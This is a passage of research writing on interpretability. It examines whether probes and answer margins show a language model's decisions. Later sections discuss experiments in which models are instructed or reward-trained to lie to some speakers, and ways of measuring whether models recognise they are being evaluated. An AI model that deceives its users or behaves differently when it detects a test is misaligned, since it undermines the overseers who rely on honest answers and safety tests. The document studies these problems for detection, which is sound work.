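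Testing whether the signal contributes to the answer requires an intervention, because the question is causal. Harding's ideal intervention makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the probes for all other properties roughly as they were. If the answer does not get worse, the premise fails. If the answer does get worse, it has to do so in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should bring both to about 50%. A switch to "was" would also make the prediction worse, but would not show that the model had used this information. Similarly, removing information about violence should leave the model unsure between Yes and No. If it begins to write "The passage" instead, the intervention has probably damaged something else. No real experiment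 can check every probe or control for every other property, and Harding accepts that the evidence for such claims is a matter of degree.

The fifth premise matters to anyone who wants to infer from a Yes that the model will also treat the passage as violent when translating or summarising it. The premise fails if the state predicts the model's answers to the question but not what the model does when the question isn't asked. *Representation in large language models* makes a related objection to Harding's criteria, arguing that defining representation relative to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so weaker as explanations. A state could then represent violence for answering a question but not for writing a summary.

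### The sign of the margin

On a deflationary view, these requirements for a "decision" are too strict. In a forced choice, the sign of the margin determines the answer, so the decision is the sign of the margin. This view has considerable merit because the margin needs no labels and its effect on the answer is certain. It also discourages talk of hidden verdicts that would never affect what a model does.

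Treating the sign of the margin between "yes" and "no" as the model's decision has a weakness, because every prompt produces a sign. If someone replaces the passage with "N/A", the margin is still positive or negative, so the model would count as having decided whether the passage is violent even though there is no passage to judge.

Qwen3-0.6B is a realistic case of the same problem. It answered YES to all 1,200 items. On the deflationary view, each answer was a decision that the conclusion followed, but on the narrower definition none was a decision about validity, because the model would have answered YES either way. Harding explains why a single item cannot settle whether the model made such a decision. A hidden state carries information only as one of several states that the model could have been in. The same is true of answers, so an answer that never varies has zero mutual information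 with validity or anything else.

The model's margins ranked the problems fairly well, but with sampling they would have affected the answers only slightly. Even at the fitted cut-off, a margin of 2.93, YES has a chance of about 95% in a forced choice. Moving the cut-off gives better labels, but the researcher then supplies the last step of the decision. By contrast, adding four worked examples to the prompt makes the model's own answers vary with validity.

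A deflationist can accept this and reply that the remaining questions are about what the margin depends on, and that we can ask them without using the word "decision". This reply seems right. In a forced choice, the margin satisfies the fourth premise by definition, but the other premises still need to be checked.

### A model told to answer falsely

Suppose the prompt instructs the model to give a false answer about "Bob punches Joe", and it replies No. A probe trained on expert labels might still read "violent" while the margin is negative. These results can be consistent, since the model may have decided that the passage is violent and then answered No to follow the instruction. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about belief. A model that aims to deceive does better with true beliefs, as an honest one does, but it behaves quite differently. The output depends on both the model's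 belief and what the model is trying to do.

An intervention could distinguish a model that says No because it was told to answer falsely from one that says No because it misjudged the passage. Harding tests for misrepresentation by pushing the hidden state towards the correct label and checking whether the output improves. This push should turn No into Yes if the model misjudged the passage as peaceful, but change little if the model was following the instruction, because its state was already correct. Pushing the state towards "peaceful" should make a model that follows the instruction say Yes, whereas an honest model would say No. If neither push has any effect, the model may be using a shortcut, such as answering No whenever the prompt asks for a falsehood.

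### An answer that settles during written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, one can also ask when it decides. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, answer this with a version of the yes-no margin that they can compute at any point in the reply. Let ξ be the model's state after some stretch of text. The score of a possible continuation y is the log probability that the model writes it from there:

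S(y | ξ) = log p(y₁ | ξ) + log p(y₂ | ξ, y₁) + …

Each answer a has a specified set V(a) of wordings, such as "Verdict: yes". The score of the answer combines their probabilities, and δ compares the two answers:

S(a | ξ) = log Σ exp S(y | ξ), summed over all y in V(a)

δ(ξ) = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ)

If each answer can be worded only one way, as a single token, δ equals the yes-no margin, because the sum that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both answers and cancels.

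Now let δ_t be the value after t tokens of the reply, a_t the answer that δ_t favours, and a* the final answer. The onset t_onset is the first token at which a simple program, the parser, can find an answer in the reply. The commitment time and the lead are

t_commit = min { t < t_onset : |δ_t| ≥ γ, and a_s = a* for all s from t until just before t_onset }

lead = t_onset − t_commit

The main experiments use γ = 2, at which the favoured answer has a probability of about 88%. Suppose δ is 3.0, −0.5, 0.8, 2.6, 1.1 and 4.0 after the first six tokens, and the seventh token is the final "yes". The commitment time is then 4 and the lead is 3. The first value, 3.0, does not count because δ then turns negative. The drop to 1.1 does not change the commitment time because δ only has to keep its sign from that point on.

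Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct work out whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model filled in five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity and the verdict. In all 96 replies the preference settled before the verdict, with a mean lead of 17.4 tokens and a median of 10. These leads may be less impressive than they sound, because the parser registers an answer only at the verdict, while a reader can already tell the answer from the parity line. By a rough count, the last two lines take up about 10 tokens, so the typical preference may have settled only after the model had written the total. A replication with stricter templates had a mean lead of 3.5 tokens on this task.

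A second task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, gives better evidence of an early decision. The model's preference settled an average of 31 tokens before the verdict, which came at about token 37. The model got 10 of the 64 problems wrong, and in 8 of those the preference had settled on the wrong answer before the verdict. The measure therefore tracks the model's answer rather than the correct one, as a readout of a decision should.

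The parity task also shows that a margin read too early can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops as soon as |δ| reaches 2 and the latest signs (up to three) agree. On average, it stopped before the model had written one full token. The margin was already large, although the model had not yet added any of the four numbers, and its sign matched the model's final answer in only 52% of cases, which is close to chance. The sign then flipped about four times per reply, and a deflationist would have to count each flip as a change of mind.

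Zhang and colleagues do not claim to measure belief, because δ depends on the chosen wordings. They also did not gain control of the answer. Their strongest intervention along a direction that predicts δ moved δ by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58, and changed none of the final answers in a small test.

Other work also finds that reasoning models can settle on an answer before they finish reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp change from passing guesses to a stable answer, often within one reasoning step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. This point is not always visible in the text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a sentence that settles on the final action in only 753 of 1,276 decisions.

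A probe's prediction at the last prompt token is weaker evidence of a decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Pushing the hidden states along the direction for this choice changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The signal plausibly contributes to the choice where the rate was 79%, but it may do little more than predict the choice where the rate was 7%. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could decode information about carried digits at the prompt, yet the answer the model itself favoured usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. A probe at the last prompt token has found a decision only if the model already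 favours the answer, keeps favouring it, and would answer differently if someone changed the hidden state the probe reads.

### A judgment that exists only because someone asked

The hidden states over "Bob punches Joe", which come before the question, may represent a punch without classifying the passage. In that case, the model classifies the passage only after the question.

A verdict that a model forms only in response to a question could still be a real judgment. Someone who has never wondered whether 391 is prime can work out that it is 17 × 23, and the result is a judgment about 391 even though a question prompted it. Similarly, a model may compute from the passage whether it is violent, reach the same verdict under different wordings and base its answer on that verdict. The first four premises can all hold even if the model had not formed the verdict before the question.

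The readout may be an artefact of the question, which supplies the category, allows only two replies and may favour one of them. A model trained to answer questions will probably say Yes or No even if it has no basis for either. If asked whether passages are "morvish", an invented word, it might even answer consistently, because the word resembles real ones, and a probe could then learn to predict its answers. That would not be a good reason to conclude that the model normally classifies things as morvish or not. Its answers about violence might also be produced only in response to the question and play no part in anything else it does.

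The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different claims. "The model judged the passage to be violent when asked" needs only the first four premises and can be true whatever the origin of the judgment. "The model regards the passage as violent" suggests something that existed before the question and persists after it. Even this does not strictly require a stored verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on many accounts belief needs no internal representation, so a stable disposition to give the same verdict might be enough. They still look for internal representations because a language model's behaviour offers so little other evidence, and they leave open how stable its beliefs should be over time. A moderator who only wants to sort passages can use the elicited verdict. Someone who wants to predict what a model will do with a violent passage when nobody asks about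 violence needs a test that omits the question.

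## Whether the probe reads the wording of the text or the next word

A linear probe that classifies "Bob punches Joe" as violent may be detecting the model's judgment that the sentence is violent, the verb "punches", or the Yes that the model is about to write. In most test sets these occur together, since violent passages contain violent verbs and a good model answers Yes to them, so a high score can't show which of them the probe depends on. To separate them, researchers have to find cases in which they differ, or measure how well a classifier does with only one of them.

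### Control tasks

Some probes succeed by memorising a label for each word in the training set and reusing it when the word appears again. A flexible probe can do this because the hidden state over a word usually identifies that word quite precisely. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a task that it could learn only that way.

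The real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random for every distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Punches" might always count as an adverb and "thanks" always as a preposition. Knowing grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember what goes with it. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

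selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, an older kind of language model. The results for three probes show why the second accuracy matters:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

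The three probes are practically equal in accuracy on the real task. But the network with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

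Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn random labels. In the random-label test described earlier, however, all three of the methods that Li and colleagues compared did much worse on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the control score also depends on how well the hidden states identify words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is close to trivial and unlike natural language, because a lookup table nearly solves it. If the table guesses the most common label for words it has never seen, its accuracy is

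1 − (share of new words) × (share of labels other than the most common one)

Suppose 3% of the words are new and 85% of those have a label other than the one the probe guesses. A probe that has memorised the labels of all the other words then has an accuracy of 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97%. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Memorising adds to that number, and researchers don't have to tune the size of the probe to get a sensible result.

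Control tasks matter less for a prompted probe, which takes one hidden state from each passage, because memorising passages doesn't help the probe when it is tested on new ones. A control task would have to assign random labels to something that recurs across passages, such as the main verb.

High selectivity can show that a probe did not just memorise its training data, but it doesn't rule out an easy cue in the text to the right label. A probe for violence that had merely learned to detect verbs like "punches" and "kicks" would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states genuinely encode the property in question, which is too strong a conclusion for violence.

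### What the text gives away

Researchers can check whether the wording alone predicts the labels by training a text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the same labels as the probe but not the model's hidden states. It can be as simple as logistic regression on word counts.

Villuri and colleagues used two text-only baselines for their logic problems. One measured how many words the conclusion shares with the premises and had an AUROC of 0.759. The other used vectors from a general-purpose text encoder and had an AUROC of 0.642. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B reached 0.964. Its advantage appeared late in the model, with probes at 0.60 or below through layer 4 and at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model computes a judgment. That seems right, but the model could have computed how plausible the conclusion sounds without checking it against the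 premises.

One test of this removed the premises from the prompt or replaced them with those of another problem. The probe had an AUROC of 0.962 with the matching premises, 0.817 with no premises, and 0.828 with another problem's premises. It therefore kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over chance (0.5) when the question of validity no longer made sense.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of invalid conclusion. When a fixed rule negated the valid conclusion to produce the invalid one, a probe without premises reached 0.933, because a negated sentence often sounds odd enough to stand out. When the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence with the same words in different roles, the probe reached only 0.592 without premises but 0.915 with them. To reach the higher score, the probe must have used something about how the conclusion relates to the premises.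 Word counts could not distinguish most of these invalid conclusions from the valid ones, since they contain exactly the same words.

The role swaps are the best evidence in the logic study that the probe detects validity, but there were only 46 of them. In the main set of 1,200 problems, 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions were simple reversals of a statement, which are probably among the easiest to recognise on their own. The figure of 0.964 therefore overstates how well the probe detects validity itself.

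The maze task removes this problem. An ant starts at the origin, and after "move 3 units left; move 2 units up" it is at (−3, 2). The model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong positions look alike as a group, and a probe that wasn't given the path had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, the full probe for Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the yes-no margin. On longer paths, as described earlier, there was almost no signal to detect.

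On the maze, where the wording of the candidate gave no help, the probe did much worse than on the logic problems, though the maze may also be harder for so small a model. Even a score of 0.704 does not require the model to work out where the ant ends up. A path that goes left and never right cannot end on the right-hand side, so comparing the directions in the path with the sign of the first coordinate would already beat chance. A control that removes the whole path cannot rule out this shortcut.

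Wording is an even bigger problem when the model writes its own conclusions. In that design, ten visible features matched or beat Villuri and colleagues' probes. With crude keyword grading, the features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856 on problems unlike those in training. When two language models graded a 4-billion-parameter model's answers carefully but leniently, the features scored 0.970 and the probe 0.837, and combining the two did not improve the result. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than any probe.

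Keyword grading counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, though only 5.5% passed strict grading. A probe that has learned to detect the keywords still does well on new problems, because the same grading rule supplies their labels. The hidden states may still contain more than this, but a probe's success on free text is weak evidence of it until someone has tested how well the visible features of the text predict the same labels. This is one reason to prefer questions with a one-word answer.

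### The kind of situation and the decision

A probe may also detect what kind of case a text presents, which can be easy to mistake for the model's decision. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) separated the two in Qwen3-8B, which had to follow a conversation among several people and either speak up or stay silent. The scenarios called for five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. Mendi and Bent trained one probe to predict whether the model would speak and another to identify the kind of contribution.

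Just before the model began to reason in writing, the probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.664. Logistic regression on weighted word counts from the conversation reached 0.631, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of either figure. The hidden states thus gave little sign of the decision beyond what the words could predict. The probe for the kind of contribution had a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for chance among five kinds and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model apparently encoded what kind of situation it was in well before it reached a decision. Mendi and Bent note that the kind of situation is a property of the text, so this result mostly reflects comprehension.

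By the end of the reasoning, the pattern had reversed. The situation probe fell to 0.335, not far above the result with shuffled labels, while the decision probe rose to 0.976. Three quarters of the way through, the decision probe was still near the word-count baseline. The late rise is limited evidence because that baseline counted only the words of the conversation, and the model may well have stated its decision in the reasoning by then. A fair baseline at that point would also count the words of the reasoning.

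A probe could also score well on Mendi and Bent's data by recognising where a text came from, because most cases in which the model should speak came from specially constructed scenarios, while many in which it should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue. They therefore compared cases within one kind of scenario, and the score of the probe applied before the model's reasoning fell close to the word-count baseline. Probes trained on three-line versions of the scenarios also performed near chance on complete conversations. However, new probes trained on complete conversations detected a modest signal before the reasoning that the words alone did not provide.

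### The candidate the model is about to mention

Text-only baselines cannot detect whether a probe is reading the next word, because the model produces that word. A hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to write the next word. If that word is the answer, a probe for the answer can succeed even without a settled decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this in written reasoning, where a model may name several candidate answers before it concludes.

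Suppose a model has to identify a person from clues and writes, "It could be Ada, but she was away that day, so the answer is Bea." At the token just before "Ada", the imminent mention (the candidate the model is about to write) is Ada, but the final answer is Bea. A probe that tracks the next word should point to Ada at that token, while a probe that tracks the decision should point to Bea if the model has already decided.

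Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of artificial puzzles in which no surface feature of the text marks the right candidate. They used only replies that ended with the right answer. From each, they took the hidden states at the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the reasoning had not yet mentioned the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on these hidden states, one to predict the candidate about to be mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

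The two probes differ in how well they could do by luck. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The imminent mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would already succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The emission gap subtracts the appropriate chance level from each accuracy:

gap = [accuracy for the imminent mention − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for the final answer − average of 1/K]

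For Qwen3.5-4B this comes to (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The table gives the main results, with chance levels in brackets.

| Model and task | Cases | Imminent mention | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

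(For logical deduction, a public set of ordering puzzles, too few replies met the strict condition, so some of these tokens come after the right answer has appeared.)

In both models, the probes almost always identified the next name but could barely predict the model's final answer. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first named the answer in its conclusion, the final-answer probe's accuracy was 0.182, which is chance. It was 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Measuring only the highest-scoring token would have led to the conclusion that the decision was well represented.

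To check whether the probe was too weak to find a decision that was there, Han and colleagues added a faint artificial signal for the final answer to the hidden states, a vector pointing towards the right candidate, and trained the probe again. Accuracy rose from 0.221 without the signal to 0.975 at full strength, and was still clearly higher, at 0.317, at a tenth of that strength. The probe could therefore detect a final answer encoded in this way, but a model might encode it differently.

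### When the final answer is easier to read

The result did not hold when Han and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B reasoning about multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. This time they used a probe that takes in all the hidden states up to a given token, and they applied it at every point in the reasoning where the next answer letter mentioned differed from the final one. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat the best constant guess by 0.230, and the probe for the final letter beat it by 0.628.

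The final-letter probe seems to track something like a decision. On questions with suitable tokens both before and after the model first mentioned its final letter, the probe's accuracy was already 0.731 before that mention and rose to 0.900 afterwards. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, which suggests that it tracks the model's choice rather than the truth.

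The margins of 0.230 and 0.628 are not directly comparable, because the final letter stays the same throughout a reply while the next letter keeps changing. The reason the order reversed is also unclear, because the model, task, tokens and probe all differed from the main experiment. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and task separately using the same procedure, but on DecisionDepth their probes for the imminent mention failed to train properly. They rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that the information was absent.

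### What this means for a one-word answer

All these results concern written reasoning. In a one-word reply, the answer the model is about to mention is always its final answer, so the emission gap cannot be calculated.

The doubt about the last prompt token also applies here, because at that token the model is about to write its answer, just as it was about to write a name in Han and colleagues' main experiment. In *Why2Speak*, for example, Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose between speaking and silence without reasoning first. A probe at the last prompt token predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its decision immediately. That may be true, but the next token was the choice itself, so a probe could score this well by detecting the next word.

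Probing an earlier layer does not reliably avoid the problem. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, probes at layer 20 read the imminent mention with 0.906 accuracy, but probes at layer 16 could read neither the imminent mention nor the final answer. An unprompted probe is safer in this respect, because a model still processing the passage is not about to write Yes or No.

Sometimes a model's answers show that a probe cannot be relying on the next word alone. Qwen3-0.6B wrote YES after every logic problem, so the next word could not have helped the probe distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, though the size of the yes-no margin could have helped a good deal. When a model answers well, the next word matches the correct verdict almost every time, so researchers have to deliberately create cases where the two differ.

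### Telling the model to answer falsely

One way to test whether a probe reads the wording of the text or the next word is to instruct the model to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements were true, under instructions that were neutral, told them to be honest or told them to answer incorrectly. On plain affirmative statements, such as ones that place a city in a country, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 97% of the time when told to be honest and 10% of the time when told to deceive. Mistral-7B still answered correctly 92% of the time under the deceptive instruction.

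Long and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the answer. The label was the answer the instruction called for, which under the deceptive instruction is the opposite of the truth. The probes predicted this label well under all three instructions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps its factual information intact and that later layers switch the answer.

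Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their probes cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the model is about to give. Under the deceptive instruction, a probe for the prescribed answer is a probe for the truth with its sign reversed. It would succeed whether the hidden states contained the truth or only the lie the model was about to tell. A single probe used under all three instructions would be more informative. If it kept predicting the prescribed answer, it would be following the output, but if its predictions were reversed under the deceptive instruction, it would be following the truth.

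They also found that the deceptive instruction changed the hidden states much more than the honest one did, most sharply between about layers 10 and 16 in Llama. Some of this change could come from the instruction's wording, which describes the model as dishonest. But the wording probably doesn't explain all of it, because the honest instruction also added words to the neutral one and barely changed the hidden states.

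### Probes trained only on truthful answers

Researchers often train truth probes on prompts where the model is expected to answer truthfully, then apply them where it may be lying. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates a weakness of this approach with a small game. The prompt states whether a flag is set to 0 or 1, and then a speaker asks the model for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. When the speaker is an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true value or the prescribed answer, and testing it on more ally prompts cannot show which one it has learned.

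With rivals the two labels are opposites. If a true value of 1 gets a higher score than a true value of 0, the pair is in the right order for truth and in the wrong order for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs of one and the same probe on rival prompts must therefore add up to 1:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally prompts then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer when he tested it on rival prompts. One could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the result is just what one would expect if it had learned to detect that. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival prompts together, with the true value as the label,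 its AUROC on the same rival prompts was 1.000. The truth was still there to read. (The second probe also had about twice as much training data, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts.)

Training a probe on allies does not always cause this failure, so the training data did not determine which kind of probe would result. In two models that learned to give rivals the same value every time, regardless of the truth, the probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

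### Changing the symbols

There is still the word or letter that the model is about to write. If a model always reports a value of 1 by writing "1", then the prescribed answer and the next token are the same thing. Jayabahu separated them by putting a new code into every prompt, for example "reply L if the value is 0, or K if the value is 1", and by choosing the letters and their meanings at random each time. With the flag set to 1, the possibilities for one pair of letters are:

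| Code in the prompt | Speaker | True value | Prescribed answer | Letter to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L means 0, K means 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| L means 0, K means 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| K means 0, L means 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 | L |
| K means 0, L means 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 | K |

If the flag is set to 0, the last two columns swap their values. A probe that detects the letter K matches the truth in only half of the rows, and so does a probe that detects a prescribed answer of 1. Only a probe for the true value is right in every row. The random letters and the rivals are both necessary, because random letters alone don't separate the truth from the prescribed answer when all the speakers are allies, and rivals alone don't separate the prescribed answer from the token that expresses it.

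In Mistral-7B, one of the two models that gave rivals a constant answer, a probe at the final layer predicted which kind of letter would come next with an AUROC of 0.975, and another predicted the true value with an AUROC of 1.000. So the last prompt token can encode information about both the next word and a fact that does not determine that word.

The same design would work for violence. The prompt could ask the model to write K for a violent passage and L for a peaceful one, swap the letters at random, and tell the model to give the wrong answer in half of the cases. A probe that still separated violent from peaceful passages could not be relying on the next letter or the answer it stands for. It could still be relying on the verb, so the text-only baseline remains necessary. Arbitrary letters also confuse some models, as the reversed margins in the logic study showed, so researchers have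 to check that the model still follows the code. Jayabahu's most consistent liars did follow it, telling allies the truth at least 98.7% of the time.

More importantly for classification, the prompt in Jayabahu's main experiment states the value of the flag outright, so the probe may have found a stored copy of the prompt, much as a violence probe may find the word "punches". He therefore built a version in which the model has to work out the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter than the second. The rule varies, so neither the numbers nor the rule alone reveals the answer. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals, probes trained on both kinds of speaker were at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas they could read a stated value by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the value.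 But the model lied to rivals only part of the time in this version, and Jayabahu could not train any model to lie reliably about a value it had to infer.

Jayabahu also found that changing only the prompt's wording can change what a retrained probe measures. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under 15 different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. He trained one probe on ally prompts with a reference wording and applied it to the other 14 wordings. He also trained a new probe on ally prompts for each of those 14. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally prompt correctly, but on the same rival prompts the original probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the new one 0.080. Across the 14 wordings, the AUROC on rival prompts ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the new probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the original. When researchers retrain a probe for each prompt, a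 large difference in results may therefore come from a change in the probe rather than in the model.

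## How much the result depends on the prompt

If rewording a prompt can change what a retrained probe detects, a direction found under one prompt may mostly reflect the wording, rather than the concept the prompt names or the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this by changing only the prompt around a fixed set of texts. The concept studied was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers want to measure it because safety tests are of little use if a model behaves differently when it recognises them.

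### One concept, 36 pairs of framings

The usual method for measuring evaluation awareness collects hidden states under prompts that announce an evaluation and under prompts that describe ordinary use (deployment). It then subtracts one mean from the other:

d = mean(h under the evaluation framing) − mean(h under the deployment framing)

The product d·h gives each new text a score. At every layer, AUROC shows how well these scores separate texts taken from tests from texts taken from real use. The model's overall score is the largest distance from chance at any layer:

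score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

Some studies correlate this score with model size to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested. But the method doesn't specify how to word the two framings. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same throughout. He then used the direction from each pair to score the same 400 texts.

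The table shows three of the pairs for four Qwen2.5 models. All three pairs use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial in which human supervisors watch the session, and differ only in the deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
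| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Awareness seems to grow with model size under the first framing and to shrink under the last, though nearly all of the downward trend comes from the smallest model's high score. The correlation was positive in 21 of the 36 pairs and negative in 15.

Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of +0.60 across 15 models, while Manek reported a negative correlation across 11. Both values lie within Noël's range, and he attributes the disagreement to the prompts. His experiment shows that prompts could produce such a disagreement, but the two studies also used largely different models.

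A correlation over four points could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the 400 texts into random halves 20 times and fitted each pair's slope separately on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set. A given pair of framings therefore produces much the same trend on new texts. He also repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlation was again positive for some pairs and negative for others, though for OLMo-2 it was positive for 83% of pairs.

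The directions show the same pattern. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but with different task texts, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For two directions built from different pairs of framings, the average was 0.375, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. These comparisons cover ten models from four families.

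Noël also divided the variance of the directions into a part common to all pairs (27.3%), a part specific to the evaluation framing (39.9%) and a part specific to the deployment framing (31.5%). The average of 0.375 includes directions that share one of their two framings. Each pair has 35 others to compare with, of which five share its evaluation framing and five its deployment framing, so the three shares imply an average of

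0.273 + (5/35) × 0.399 + (5/35) × 0.315 ≈ 0.375

Two directions that share neither framing should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. They overlap somewhat, but most of each direction comes from its particular framings.

### Why more prompts help where more items do not

Suppose model A scores 0.25 under one pair of framings and 0.15 under another, while model B scores 0.15 and 0.25. The first pair suggests that A is more aware of being tested, and the second suggests that B is. Scoring ten thousand more texts would make all four scores more precise but wouldn't resolve the contradiction. Averaging over many pairs of framings would help, because the effects specific to each pair would tend to cancel out.

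Noël measured this with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose results depend on the choice of examiner, questions or occasion. It divides the variance in the scores among these sources and then calculates how reliably the test ranks whatever it is meant to compare. For k pairs of framings and n blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

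Here σ²(m) is the variance between the models' long-run averages, σ²(mw) is the variance that arises because framings affect some models differently from others, σ²(mi) is the corresponding variance for items, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. The coefficient is close to 1 if new prompts and items would rank the models in the same order, and close to 0 if the new ranking would have little relation to the old one. A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount does not lower the coefficient, because it leaves the order unchanged.

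Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance. With one pair of framings and one sample of items, the usual design in such studies, the coefficient was 0.018 (or 0.012 by a slightly different calculation). Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

The formula explains this difference. If the variance between models is set to 1, Noël's results imply a model-by-framing variance of about 47 and a model-by-item variance of about 3.5. With one pair of framings and unlimited items, the item terms vanish and the coefficient is 1 / (1 + 47), or about 0.02. With unlimited framings and the four blocks of items in the experiment, it is 1 / (1 + 3.5/4), or about 0.53, which matches his figure apart from rounding. A coefficient close to 1 would require both more framings and more items.

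If the four models were equally aware of being tested, even a perfect method would attribute no variance to them, so a small share of the variance does not by itself show that the method is bad. But if they were equally aware, their scores should also rise and fall together as the framing changes, and they did not. Agreement between the 36 rankings of the models was 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1.

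The number of prompts needed depends on how much the models really differ. Noël takes 0.80 as the conventional standard for the coefficient. If the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine pairs of framings would be enough to reach it. With the much smaller differences he measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would be enough without more items. Analyzing the two kinds of framing separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation framings.

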